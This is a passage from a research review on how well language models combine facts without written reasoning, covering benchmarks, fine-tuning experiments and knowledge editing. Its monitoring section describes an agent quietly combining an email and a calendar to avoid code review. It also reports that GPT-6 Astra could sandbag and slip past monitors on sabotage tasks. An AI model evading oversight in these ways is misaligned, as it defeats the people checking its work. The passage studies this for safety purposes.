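Scores differed greatly by type of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. About 96% of the 7,232 questions have a year as their bridge, so the overall score is close to the score for years. Only 166 have a country, and even fewer remain after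 removing the ones a model didn't know or could have guessed.

Yang and colleagues think models may do better when the bridge entity is a country because training text more often presents facts about a country together, or already combined. They also used the Patchscopes method to look for the bridge entity inside Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found it more often when it was a country than when it was a year. So on the questions that models tend to get wrong, the result of the first lookup seems harder to detect inside the model.

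Scores were about three times as high on a comparable set of questions without this filtering. Yang and colleagues also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap in GPT-3. For 85% of them, the first item and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus, so GPT-3's true gap on those questions was probably larger than Press and colleagues measured.

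However, some successes are hard to explain as shortcuts. The complete training data of OLMo 7B, a small open model, is public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the first item and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. They tested the model at 557 saved stages of training. Of the 110 two-hop questions whose facts it learned at some point, it answered 13 correctly at some stage, and for 12 of those it learned the single facts first. Even a small model can therefore combine facts it has only seen separately, but it rarely does.

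Later models have done much better on questions that resemble the year questions. In Greenblatt's test, the bridge is usually a number, and many questions turn that number into a year and ask who won a prize that year. On his two-hop questions, GPT-4 got 9.7%, close to the 5.7% that GPT-4o got with year bridges in 2024, but Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, or 46% without filler. The two sets of questions differ, but it seems clear that the problem with years was not a fixed limit of language models. Size alone may not account for the improvement, since Yang and colleagues found that larger models in the same family did only slightly better than smaller ones.

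ImplicitHop's October 2026 scores of 37 to 64% from memory are harder to place on this scale because its 30 relations include directors and fathers, and Detkov and colleagues don't break the results down by type of bridge. Their filter for shortcuts relied on Wikidata links and entity names, so it couldn't catch chains whose two ends appear together in ordinary text. Some correct answers may therefore come from shortcuts, in which case the real gap between prompt and memory is wider than it appears.

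### GPT-6 Astra

The largest jump so far came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That month, Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions that he wrote himself, so neither model could have seen them in training. He told the models to answer immediately and checked that OpenAI's system had recorded no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

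One group of his questions shows what each added hop costs. They all ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor, and the inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city. The questions differ in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
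| Names it (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| Last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but "longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but "Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall to 20% in the last row is too large for that. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop probably comes from the extra step. Subramani says Astra can manage four or five hops, including one or more fairly rare facts, while Sol manages two or three. He describes the test as a way to build intuition, with no error bars and unrealistic tasks, and says Astra may skip some steps in a few questions.

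Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. If such a network finds the bridge entity only after passing the layer that holds the second fact, it could still retrieve that fact on a later pass.

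Small looped models do work this way. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a model trained on artificial facts found the bridge entity in its first loop with near certainty and combined the facts in its second. It was much less reliable on combinations unlike those in its training. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the best small models solved chains of up to 25 hops, the longest tested, in ten loops.

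Subramani finds looping a plausible explanation, even though by his account Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Each loop gives the network another chance to retrieve a stored fact, and the network can pass much more information between loops than a single written word holds. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, but Subramani finds that unsatisfying because something specific must allow Astra to make more lookups in a row.

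A broader set of tests points to the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, also from September 2026, estimates how long a task takes a person when Astra has a 50% chance of completing it without written reasoning. The rough estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it fails. To get a sensible curve, the researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate was 2.5 hours. But on the 16 benchmarks that each gave a usable figure, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes.

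On the suite's multi-hop lookup task, Astra scored 100% with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The researchers' post doesn't explain how the task works, but its name suggests that the model looks up the facts in the prompt. If so, models have become much better at combining facts from the prompt as well as from memory, and Kimi's 29% at six hops is a poor guide to what the strongest closed models can do.

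### Overseeing models by reading their reasoning

People or other models can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought and looking for harmful plans. This works only if the model has to write its plans down. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety (TNW, 2026).

Research on two-hop questions bears on that condition. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models struggle to combine even two facts without writing out their reasoning, this is evidence that they would also have to write out the much more complex reasoning needed to cause serious harm. GPT-4o's scores supported this view in 2024, at 7.6% without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. The newer results support it much less, and Astra's support it least.

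The argument would have a second problem even if models had not improved. Most of the reassuring results come from facts in memory, whereas an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools) often has the relevant facts in its context. Suppose an email in an agent's inbox says that Priya reviews every change to the payment system, and a calendar it has opened shows that Priya is away until Monday. An agent that wants to make a change without review only has to combine those two facts, and both are in its context. A test of memory alone might suggest that a model would fail at this about half the time. But the models in ImplicitHop combined two facts from the prompt every time, so the agent could probably make the connection without writing anything about it.

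Real tasks may be harder than the email and calendar example. The useful facts may be spread over hundreds of pages with nothing to show which one leads to which, and the agent may not know what it is looking for. That is closer to the graph test, where the same models did poorly at two hops. The facts may also be missing from the context. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked whether any realistic danger would require a model to connect facts it had never seen together. Another replied that the relevant information probably won't be in context when a misaligned AI has its best opportunities to escape or commit sabotage, but that the facts it needs will be much more closely related than those in multi-hop tests.

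If that is right, tests without shortcuts may be too reassuring for people who monitor models. Yang and colleagues reasonably excluded questions whose answers a model might have memorized, because they wanted to measure composition. Those questions are relevant to monitoring, though, because a model that has memorized a dangerous conclusion does not need to write out the steps that lead to it.

Agents also produce a lot of text, and some of it could serve the same purpose as Greenblatt's filler. He considers the scores with filler the most relevant to misalignment risk, because a model will usually have some tokens available for reasoning that nobody can read. Gemini 3 Pro scores 60% at two hops with filler and 46% without it.

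It is harder to say how many hops a harmful plan requires. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes about zero to three hops, that sandbagging careful testers couldn't detect takes a moderate to high number, and that a model would need a lot to copy itself out of its developer's control or take over. But he says he doesn't know how to do these things and can't be specific. Nobody else has a reliable way to judge how dangerous a model is from the number of hops it can do either, so a developer can't decide from a model's score on multi-hop questions alone whether monitoring is safe to rely on.

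It makes more sense to test the dangerous behavior directly. Developers can give a model a realistic task, with the files and messages that an agent would have, and instruct it to do something that a monitor should catch. If the model succeeds and the monitor doesn't notice, there is a problem, however many hops were involved. OpenAI did something like this with Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and could sometimes get past internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI says that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

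These tests cover only the situations someone thought to build, and a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that has its own reasons to. They also can't distinguish a model that reasons silently from one that reasons in writing but leaves out the incriminating parts. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and took this as a sign that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. How reassuring this is depends on how much Astra can work out without writing. To find out, testers could run each scenario with written reasoning switched off, once with the key facts in the agent's files and once with those facts removed.

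## Tests on invented facts taught by fine-tuning

Tests on real facts leave some doubt about what a model's training data contained, and filtering out shortcuts only reduces that doubt. Experimenters can avoid it by inventing facts and teaching them to a model by fine-tuning. If they made up all the names, no earlier text can state a combined fact, such as where a fictional person's spouse was born. They also know which training document contained which fact, and they can put the same facts in a prompt for comparison.

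The best-known experiments of this kind are in *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, November 2024), which concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without written reasoning. A later version, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, added an experiment in which a model did combine facts it had learned separately.

### Two invented facts in separate documents

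Each of the 693 chains in Balesni and colleagues' main dataset links two people and a city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They used ordinary English words as names so that each would be a single token for Llama 3. For each chain they wrote four question-answer pairs. One asks whom Russ is married to, and another asks where Hay was born. The other two ask where Russ's spouse was born, one with an immediate answer and one with the reasoning written out. They worded each question 30 ways.

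The training set contained all four questions for 450 of the chains but only the two single-fact questions for the other 243, whose two-hop questions served as the test. It had 68,580 examples in total. The 450 complete chains showed the models what an immediate answer to a two-hop question looks like, so a failure on the other 243 could not be due to unfamiliarity with the task.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data. All four learned the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all four did no better than chance, and Llama got every two-hop question wrong despite answering all the single-fact questions correctly. Bad formatting can't explain the two open models' failures, because the experimenters restricted their output to cities from the test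 set.

Accuracy alone could miss partial learning. If fine-tuning had raised the probability that a model gives to the right city from 0.4% to 2%, the model would still name a wrong city almost every time, but its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, would fall by 1.6. For Llama and Qwen, however, the loss on the right answers stayed nearly identical to the loss on shuffled ones throughout training, so the models had not learned even that much.

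The single-fact scores are weaker evidence than they look because the experimenters reused the training questions, so a model could pass by reciting memorized answers. This is unlikely, though, because the models succeeded with written reasoning on questions they had never seen, which required them to use both facts.

Written reasoning also depended on examples in the training data. When Balesni and colleagues removed them, Llama still knew the single facts but did much worse at two-hop questions with written reasoning. When the data included examples of written reasoning for 450 chains, Llama learned to reason in writing about the other 243. Training on immediate answers for the same 450 chains did not carry over to the other 243.

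### Two attempted repairs

If layer order were the only obstacle, models should have got about half of the answers right, so their chance-level accuracy suggests that there is another obstacle. Balesni and colleagues also tested layer order directly. They taught Llama the first facts while changing only layers 0 to 12, and the second facts while changing only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop examples. Because training on one kind of data tends to make a model forget the others, they went through the whole sequence twice.

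The loss on two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Staged training also lowered Llama's accuracy on single facts and on questions with written reasoning, so the test was imperfect. But both accuracies stayed above zero, so if order had been the only obstacle, the model should have combined at least a few of the facts it still knew.

The other repair tried to make the bridge entity appear inside the network. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

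total loss = language-modeling loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss applied to one hidden state, in layer 10 of Llama's 32, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity. In "the spouse of the singer of the song Imagine", that is the last token of "Imagine". One version of the loss trained the hidden state to predict the bridge entity's name under the logit lens. Another trained it to resemble the vector that represents that name in the model's input. The best values of c were 0.01 for the logit lens and 0.1 for the input vector.

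Neither version improved immediate answers. The bridge loss reached zero on the training chains but stayed high on the test chains, where the logit-lens loss was around 10 (0 is perfect) and the similarity to the input vector was around 0.2 (1 is perfect). The model had apparently memorized the required hidden state for each training chain without learning to produce the bridge entity for a new one.

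This result doesn't show whether the second lookup would work if the bridge entity were present, because it never was on the test chains. Balesni and colleagues also point out that their objective does nothing to make later layers use the bridge entity. An objective that did would require second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training a large model across many processors. Later work, including *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, got much better results by choosing a different target for the hidden state.

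### The same facts in one document or in the prompt

Balesni and colleagues next made the task easier in two ways. In one version, every training document that mentioned a chain contained both of its facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." In the other, they skipped fine-tuning and put the facts in the original Llama model's prompt, along with the ten distractor chains.

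Llama's immediate answers were sometimes right in both versions. The paper's text describes the accuracies only as non-zero, which is weak evidence of combining facts in the prompt version, since guessing would score 9%. The perfect two-hop scores on ImplicitHop are stronger evidence that models can combine facts in the prompt.

The same-document result may not show composition. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Showing" always follows "Russ" in the same document, ordinary training teaches the model to predict the city directly from the first name, without Hay. When they put other text between the two facts, sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered Llama's accuracy, though it stayed above chance, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss was lower on the correct answers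 than on shuffled ones.

But a model could beat chance here by remembering only which names shared a document. With three extra couples, a document contains four cities, so picking one of them at random would be right 25% of the time. Ruling this out would require counting how often the model names a wrong city from the right document. If it named the right city no more often than each of the other three, it would have learned only which names appear together and would not be combining the two facts.

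This matters for tests on real facts, where two related facts often share a page. The first version of the paper tested nine deployed models on real facts, using questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset. When the models had to answer immediately, they failed every question in more than half of the categories, but they did much better with written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the successes without written reasoning came from categories whose facts often appeared together in training. The revised version extends the test to 19 models but moves it to an appendix, with a warning that success on real facts can't be confidently attributed to two-hop reasoning.

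### One invented fact and one real fact

The experiment that changed the paper's conclusion used semi-synthetic chains, in which the first fact is invented and the second is real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favorite programming language. The answer depended on a fact from pretraining, that Martin Odersky created Scala.

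The experiments used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, and a separate model was fine-tuned on each set with three random seeds. The tests covered 63 kinds of two-hop question in total. Llama answered more than 99% of the questions about invented facts correctly and about 65% of the questions about real ones. It scored about 20% on two-hop questions without written reasoning, but roughly zero when both facts were invented.

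Llama missed many of the remaining 80% because it didn't know the real facts involved. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, it knew both in about 64% of the chains (0.99 × 0.65). Dividing 20% by 64% gives a composition rate of about 31%, assuming that every correct two-hop answer came from a chain whose facts the model knew.

Each set has about 20 people, so a random guess among their answers would be right about 5% of the time, and more often when several people share an answer, such as the same country. Correcting for a 5% guessing rate lowers the composition rate to about a quarter. This is below the half or more that layer order alone would predict, but much closer to it than the result for two invented facts.

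Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, because the model could not have learned a shortcut between an invented person and a real fact. They are mostly right, but some of the invented names may reveal the answer. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess Finland from the name and answer a question about the country without using the fact it had learned. Names don't suggest a favorite programming language, so this problem would affect only some of the sets.

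Results also varied a lot with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer, as they did for the countries and years in Yang and colleagues' test. So the 20% is an average over questions that range from fairly easy to nearly impossible for this model.

### Why an invented bridge might fail

Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that a name learned as an output doesn't work as an input, and this explains most of their results. Fine-tuning taught the models to produce "Hay" after a question about Russ and, separately, to produce "Showing" after a question about Hay, so the two uses of the name never had to match. The models avoid this mismatch when they write out their reasoning or when both facts appear in the same document.

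The hypothesis doesn't explain why Scala works better than Hay. One possibility is that Scala appeared many times in pretraining, sometimes as what a sentence led up to and sometimes as its subject, so Llama may already have had a representation that serves both purposes, whereas "Hay" was new as a person's name. Balesni and colleagues don't settle the question, but they found that neither the learning rate, the number of passes through the data nor the use of paraphrases explained the difference between the two experiments.

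They also point out that each invented bridge entity appeared in only two single facts and one two-hop question. Research on small transformers trained from scratch suggests that models need a higher proportion of two-hop examples before they learn to combine facts instead of memorizing answers. With so few examples for each person, training may have done little to make the models form a representation of Hay that later layers could use.

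### The reversal curse

Models also have trouble reversing a single fact from their training data, for example when asked who taught Aristotle. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse and studied it with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. To avoid this problem, Balesni and colleagues put the facts in logical order within each document.

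Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, examined it with the same celebrities. They fine-tuned six open models on descriptions in which some celebrities' names always came first and others' always came last. They then asked questions in both directions, once as open questions and once with four options. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
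|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Describe the person | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Name the person | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Describe the person | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Name the person | 86.1% | 31.4% |

(The open-question figures measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response, so they aren't strictly accuracies.)

When the name came before the description in training, Llama could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but it usually picked the right name from four options. The facts were in its weights and the candidate names were in the prompt, so the model could have recalled the description for each name and compared it with the question. Lin and colleagues found signs of this when they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The written facts began with a name in 70.5 to 100% of cases,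 depending on the model and the type of question.

When the description came before the name in training, giving Llama answer options didn't help. Its answers to open questions had an 86.1% overlap with the right name, but it picked that name from four options only 31.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama had learned to produce each celebrity's name, but not to say anything about the person when given the name.

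One would expect this if learning a name as an output doesn't make it usable as an input. But it doesn't confirm Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis, because their models had learned each bridge entity as both an output and an input. Llama could correctly answer whom Russ married and where Hay was born. The reversal curse occurs when a model hasn't learned a fact in the direction tested, whereas the two-hop failure occurs even when the model has learned both facts in the directions needed.

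### The same documents in the prompt or in fine-tuning

Comparisons between prompt and weights are fairer when both contain the same material. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of documents about invented things or put the documents in its prompt. They then measured which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability, so it could not write out any reasoning.

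On Berglund's dataset of invented celebrities, with 3,600 training examples, the model scored nearly 100% on reversed questions when the whole dataset was in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four names, because it preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question. On a simpler test with 100 invented comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

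Syllogisms are closer to two-hop questions. Each of 69 documents stated two premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the test was whether the model preferred the conclusion "All troff are yomp" to five alternatives. Balesni and colleagues' easier experiment also put both facts in one document. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, but putting the documents in the prompt did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may work on some syllogisms through word association. Training that repeats "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" makes "All X include Z" more likely without any logic, but the same association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism.

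The most realistic of their tests used a hierarchy of 110 real categories and their properties, with nonsense words in place of every noun, verb and adjective. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles, so a model might learn from one that gruds are abmes and from another that abmes are rony. The experimenters then asked it whether gruds are rony. Here too the model did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, even though the prompt included only about one in eight of the articles because longer prompts made its answers worse.

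The advantage wasn't universal. When the training articles stated only which larger category a category belonged to, the model struggled to infer its other properties, both with the articles in its prompt and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone gave some success on reversals, probably because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on syllogisms with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' plausible names with nonsense sharply lowered scores in the prompt condition, so invented words can make that condition look worse than normal words would.

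### Adding the conclusions to the training data

Since the model could draw these conclusions from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it draw them before fine-tuning. In one version, a model received a single sentence and wrote rephrasings and reversals of it, so "trillips are taller than zax" could yield "zax are shorter than trillips." In another, it received the whole training set along with one document from it, and wrote out everything that followed from combining that document with the others. The researchers then fine-tuned on the original documents plus these additions.

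Adding conclusions drawn from the documents to the training data improved results on all the factual tests, and often made fine-tuning work better than putting the documents in the prompt. The extra computation before training added no outside information. It only made explicit the conclusions that already followed from the documents.

However, a model that has trained on "gruds are rony" can recall that sentence without combining anything. The method combines the two facts earlier, while both are in a prompt, and stores the result as a single fact. It is a practical way to update a model, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at combining facts from its weights. It also requires someone to generate the conclusions for every new set of documents, and the number of possible conclusions grows quickly.

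*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), a follow-up study, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two separate invented hierarchies, each through 7,140 documents, and added conclusions to the training data for only one of them. The additions helped on that hierarchy, but on the other the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Letting the model think before it answers

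Chaudhry and colleagues then tried training the model to reason in writing about what it had learned. After teaching it the invented facts, they fine-tuned it on a few chains of thought written by a stronger model. These examples showed it how to recall related facts, question itself and check its answers. They then used reinforcement learning on 974 questions about one hierarchy, rewarding the model for correct answers. To test whether the reward alone was responsible for any improvement, they gave the same kind of training to models that had to answer without reasoning.

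The model that could reason did about as well on syllogisms as a model given all the documents in its prompt. It also did well on the second hierarchy, where it had no reasoning practice. Learning to search its memory in writing therefore carried over to new facts, unlike adding conclusions to the training data.

Reversals remained hard if no other facts supported the answer. On Berglund's celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model had some success by listing names it remembered, recalling each person's description and checking it against the question. In one example, when asked to name a record-breaking free diver, it first considered an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and several others. This works much like Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice test, except that the model has to supply its own options.

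The method fails if the model never produces the right name or recalls the description incorrectly. The experimenters had to train the model to produce random names from the dataset so that it had some chance of generating each one. Its first-attempt accuracy was still low, and the model with the documents in its prompt did much better.

These results fit the view that fine-tuned facts are mostly available to the model but hard for it to use within a single forward pass. They are not evidence that latent composition improved, because the model wrote down the intermediate facts.

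### Fine-tuned facts and pretrained facts

The main objection to all these experiments is that fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. A real fact usually appears in many pretraining documents, alongside many other facts, while an invented one is taught in a short period of extra training. If this difference matters, a model's failure to combine invented facts tells us little about how it combines facts it learned in pretraining.

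Balesni and colleagues raise this objection and offer two replies. They used 30 wordings of each fact so that models would learn the fact instead of a particular sentence, and the models' success with written reasoning suggests that this worked. They also cite earlier research that found the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text, pretrained on large amounts of synthetic text, or fine-tuned on invented facts, which suggests that pretraining and fine-tuning store facts in similar ways.

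Neither reply is conclusive. A model that can write a fact down may not be able to use it halfway through its layers, as it must to answer immediately. The reversal curse shows that pretrained and fine-tuned facts share one weakness, but one kind could still be easier for a model to combine.

Their semi-synthetic experiment is better evidence and partly supports the objection. The same 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0% to about 20% when the second fact was real. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, the same model correctly answered 51% of two-hop questions when both facts came from pretraining. The questions differed, and shortcuts may have helped with the real facts, so the rise from 20% to 51% is hard to interpret. But the three results are consistent with pretrained facts being easier to combine.

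The semi-synthetic experiment also answers part of the objection. The model got from Nadia to Scala to Odersky, so a fine-tuned first fact can evidently lead to a second lookup in latent reasoning, at least sometimes.

The test with a real second fact doesn't show why that fact helped, because two things changed at once. The second fact came from pretraining, and the bridge entity was something the model already knew a lot about. An experimenter could separate these by fine-tuning a model on invented facts about real things. Suppose one document says that Nadia's favorite language is Scala and another says that Scala's mascot is a heron. If the model can name the mascot of Nadia's favorite language, a familiar bridge entity is enough. If it can't, the problem is probably that the second fact came from fine-tuning.

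The experiment also did not test the reverse arrangement, with a real first fact and an invented second one. Balesni and colleagues summarize their result as showing that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining, which is broader than their evidence supports.

Experiments with two invented facts can produce spurious failures, in which a model seems to lack an ability that it shows under other conditions. Tests with real facts can produce spurious successes, because the model may use a shortcut instead of combining the facts. Greenblatt cites both problems in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, where he describes his own dataset of unrelated real facts as the best one available for measuring latent reasoning over several hops.

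A spurious failure could do harm by misleading people who monitor AI systems. Someone who had seen only the 0% result might have relied on AI agents planning only in writing, even though the same small model could combine facts when one of them was real.

The objection matters less for people who update models. New facts often reach a deployed model through fine-tuning, so a test with fine-tuned facts is fairly close to their situation, even if it is a poor guide to what the model can do with facts from pretraining. The main difference is that an update usually changes a fact about a real person or country, and the old version may still be stored in the model.

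## Tests of updates delivered by prompt or by weight change

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that a certain skater is a citizen of Russia, and she has since become a citizen of Japan. An experimenter can state the new fact in the prompt or use knowledge editing, which changes the weights so that the model recalls the fact without needing it in the prompt. To test either method, the experimenter can ask who is head of state of the skater's country of citizenship. With both methods, the model has to recall from pretraining who Japan's head of state is.

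The second fact comes from the weights in both conditions, as in semi-synthetic chains. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from how the new fact reaches the model, unless the edit has damaged what the model knew about Japan.

### Edited facts and their consequences

ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used to edit single facts, takes the pattern k that the subject's name produces inside one MLP and finds the smallest change ΔW to the weights W that makes this pattern produce the vector v for the new object:

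(W + ΔW) k = v

MEMIT makes similar changes in a range of layers and can insert many facts at once. MEND trains a separate network to turn the updates from ordinary fine-tuning into more local ones.

Researchers used to check mainly that an edited model could state the new fact in several wordings and that its other knowledge had not changed. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether edited models could answer questions that depend on the new fact. The researchers built chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept only those whose facts GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall individually. They had ChatGPT write three questions about each chain, then replaced one or more of the facts with false ones. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing.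 The model has to name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. A smaller dataset uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister, which changes who is married to the prime minister.

GPT-J's results on the false facts were:

| Method | Recalls the edited facts | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
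| No edit, original facts | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before any edit, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions. The chains contain only facts it knew, so this is its composition rate, although a lenient one, because one correct answer out of three wordings was enough. After MEMIT's edits, it could recall every fact of a chain separately in 91.3% of cases but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions. On the real changes, it recalled 100% of the edited facts after editing with either ROME or MEMIT but answered 0.3% of the questions.

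If the only problem were passing a hidden state from one lookup to the next, written reasoning should have fixed it. It helped only a little, so there may be another problem. An edit may work for a question worded like the one used to make it and fail when the model writes out its own steps. But GPT-J is a poor model for testing this, since written reasoning didn't help it even before the edits.

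Zhong and colleagues also tested MeLLo, a system that leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in a searchable list. The model breaks the question into smaller ones, answers each, and corrects an answer if the most relevant sentence on the list contradicts it. GPT-J scored 38.9% with MeLLo, about the same as before any edit. When the list held the edits for 3,000 questions at once, GPT-J scored 14.2%, compared with 5.4% for MEMIT. Because MeLLo writes out every intermediate answer, its success doesn't show that GPT-J could combine the facts latently.

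### The new fact in the prompt

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader benchmark, RippleEdits, which tests both what should change after an edit and what should stay the same. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model's answers about the professions of Prince's siblings and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change, but its answer about who his mother is should not. The benchmark also checks logical consequences, other names for the same person, and whether the model can still name Prince's existing siblings. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model could already recall, so the failures can't be explained by gaps in what it had learned.

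"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" compared ROME, which edits a model's weights, with a prompt that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact. Averaged over all the checks of how an edit affects related facts, the prompt scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 29 points higher on LLaMA (7 billion). On edits to randomly chosen facts, LLaMA scored 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% after ROME.

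Those averages include checks that need only one fact. On questions where the new item is the bridge, LLaMA scored 74.8% with the prompt and 47.8% after ROME for recently added facts. GPT-NeoX did better with the prompt for edits to popular entities (92.4%, against 29.4% after ROME) but worse with the prompt for recent facts (29.0%, against 54.3% after ROME). GPT-3, which Cohen and colleagues could test only with the prompt, scored 83 to 100%.

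GPT-3's scores are strong evidence against the simple skill explanation. GPT-3 could start from a fact in its prompt and then use one in its weights, as both the recall and the handoff explanations predict. However, the test was not strictly latent, because GPT-3 could write up to 20 tokens and its answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it.

Questions whose answer is the new item are less informative when the update is in the prompt. The prompt names Prince's new sibling, so a model can answer the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records by repeating that name, without working out who the founder is. GPT-3 scored 66 to 91% on these questions.

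The two methods also led to different mixes of errors. In a sample of LLaMA's errors, the answer was something like "unknown" in 71% of cases with the prompt and 45% after ROME. It was a wrong object or unrelated text in 18% of cases with the prompt and 34.5% after ROME. For someone who has to keep a model up to date, an "unknown" answer is usually a smaller problem than a wrong or unrelated one.

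These figures come from older models far weaker than today's. In 2023, updates delivered by prompt clearly worked better than updates made by editing weights, but newer editing methods need to be assessed separately.

### When the new item is the answer and when it is the bridge

The question about the skater's head of state is a bridge question. The new item, Japan, only links the two facts, and the answer is something the model had already learned about Japan. In an answer question, the new item is the answer. For example, a question might ask for the citizenship of the winner of a competition that the skater won. The model has to identify her first and then use the new fact to answer "Japan". RippleEdits scores the two kinds separately, but MQuAKE's standard score mixes them.

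The mix of question types matters because fine-tuned models do much better on answer questions than on bridge questions, which require them to do something with the new fact. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuning got 81 to 89% of answer questions right and about 30% of bridge questions across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 two-hop MQuAKE cases were answer questions. Getting 81% of those and 30% of the other 59 right gives an overall score of 71%, which is what fine-tuning scored on that model. The overall score looks respectable even though the model fails most bridge questions.

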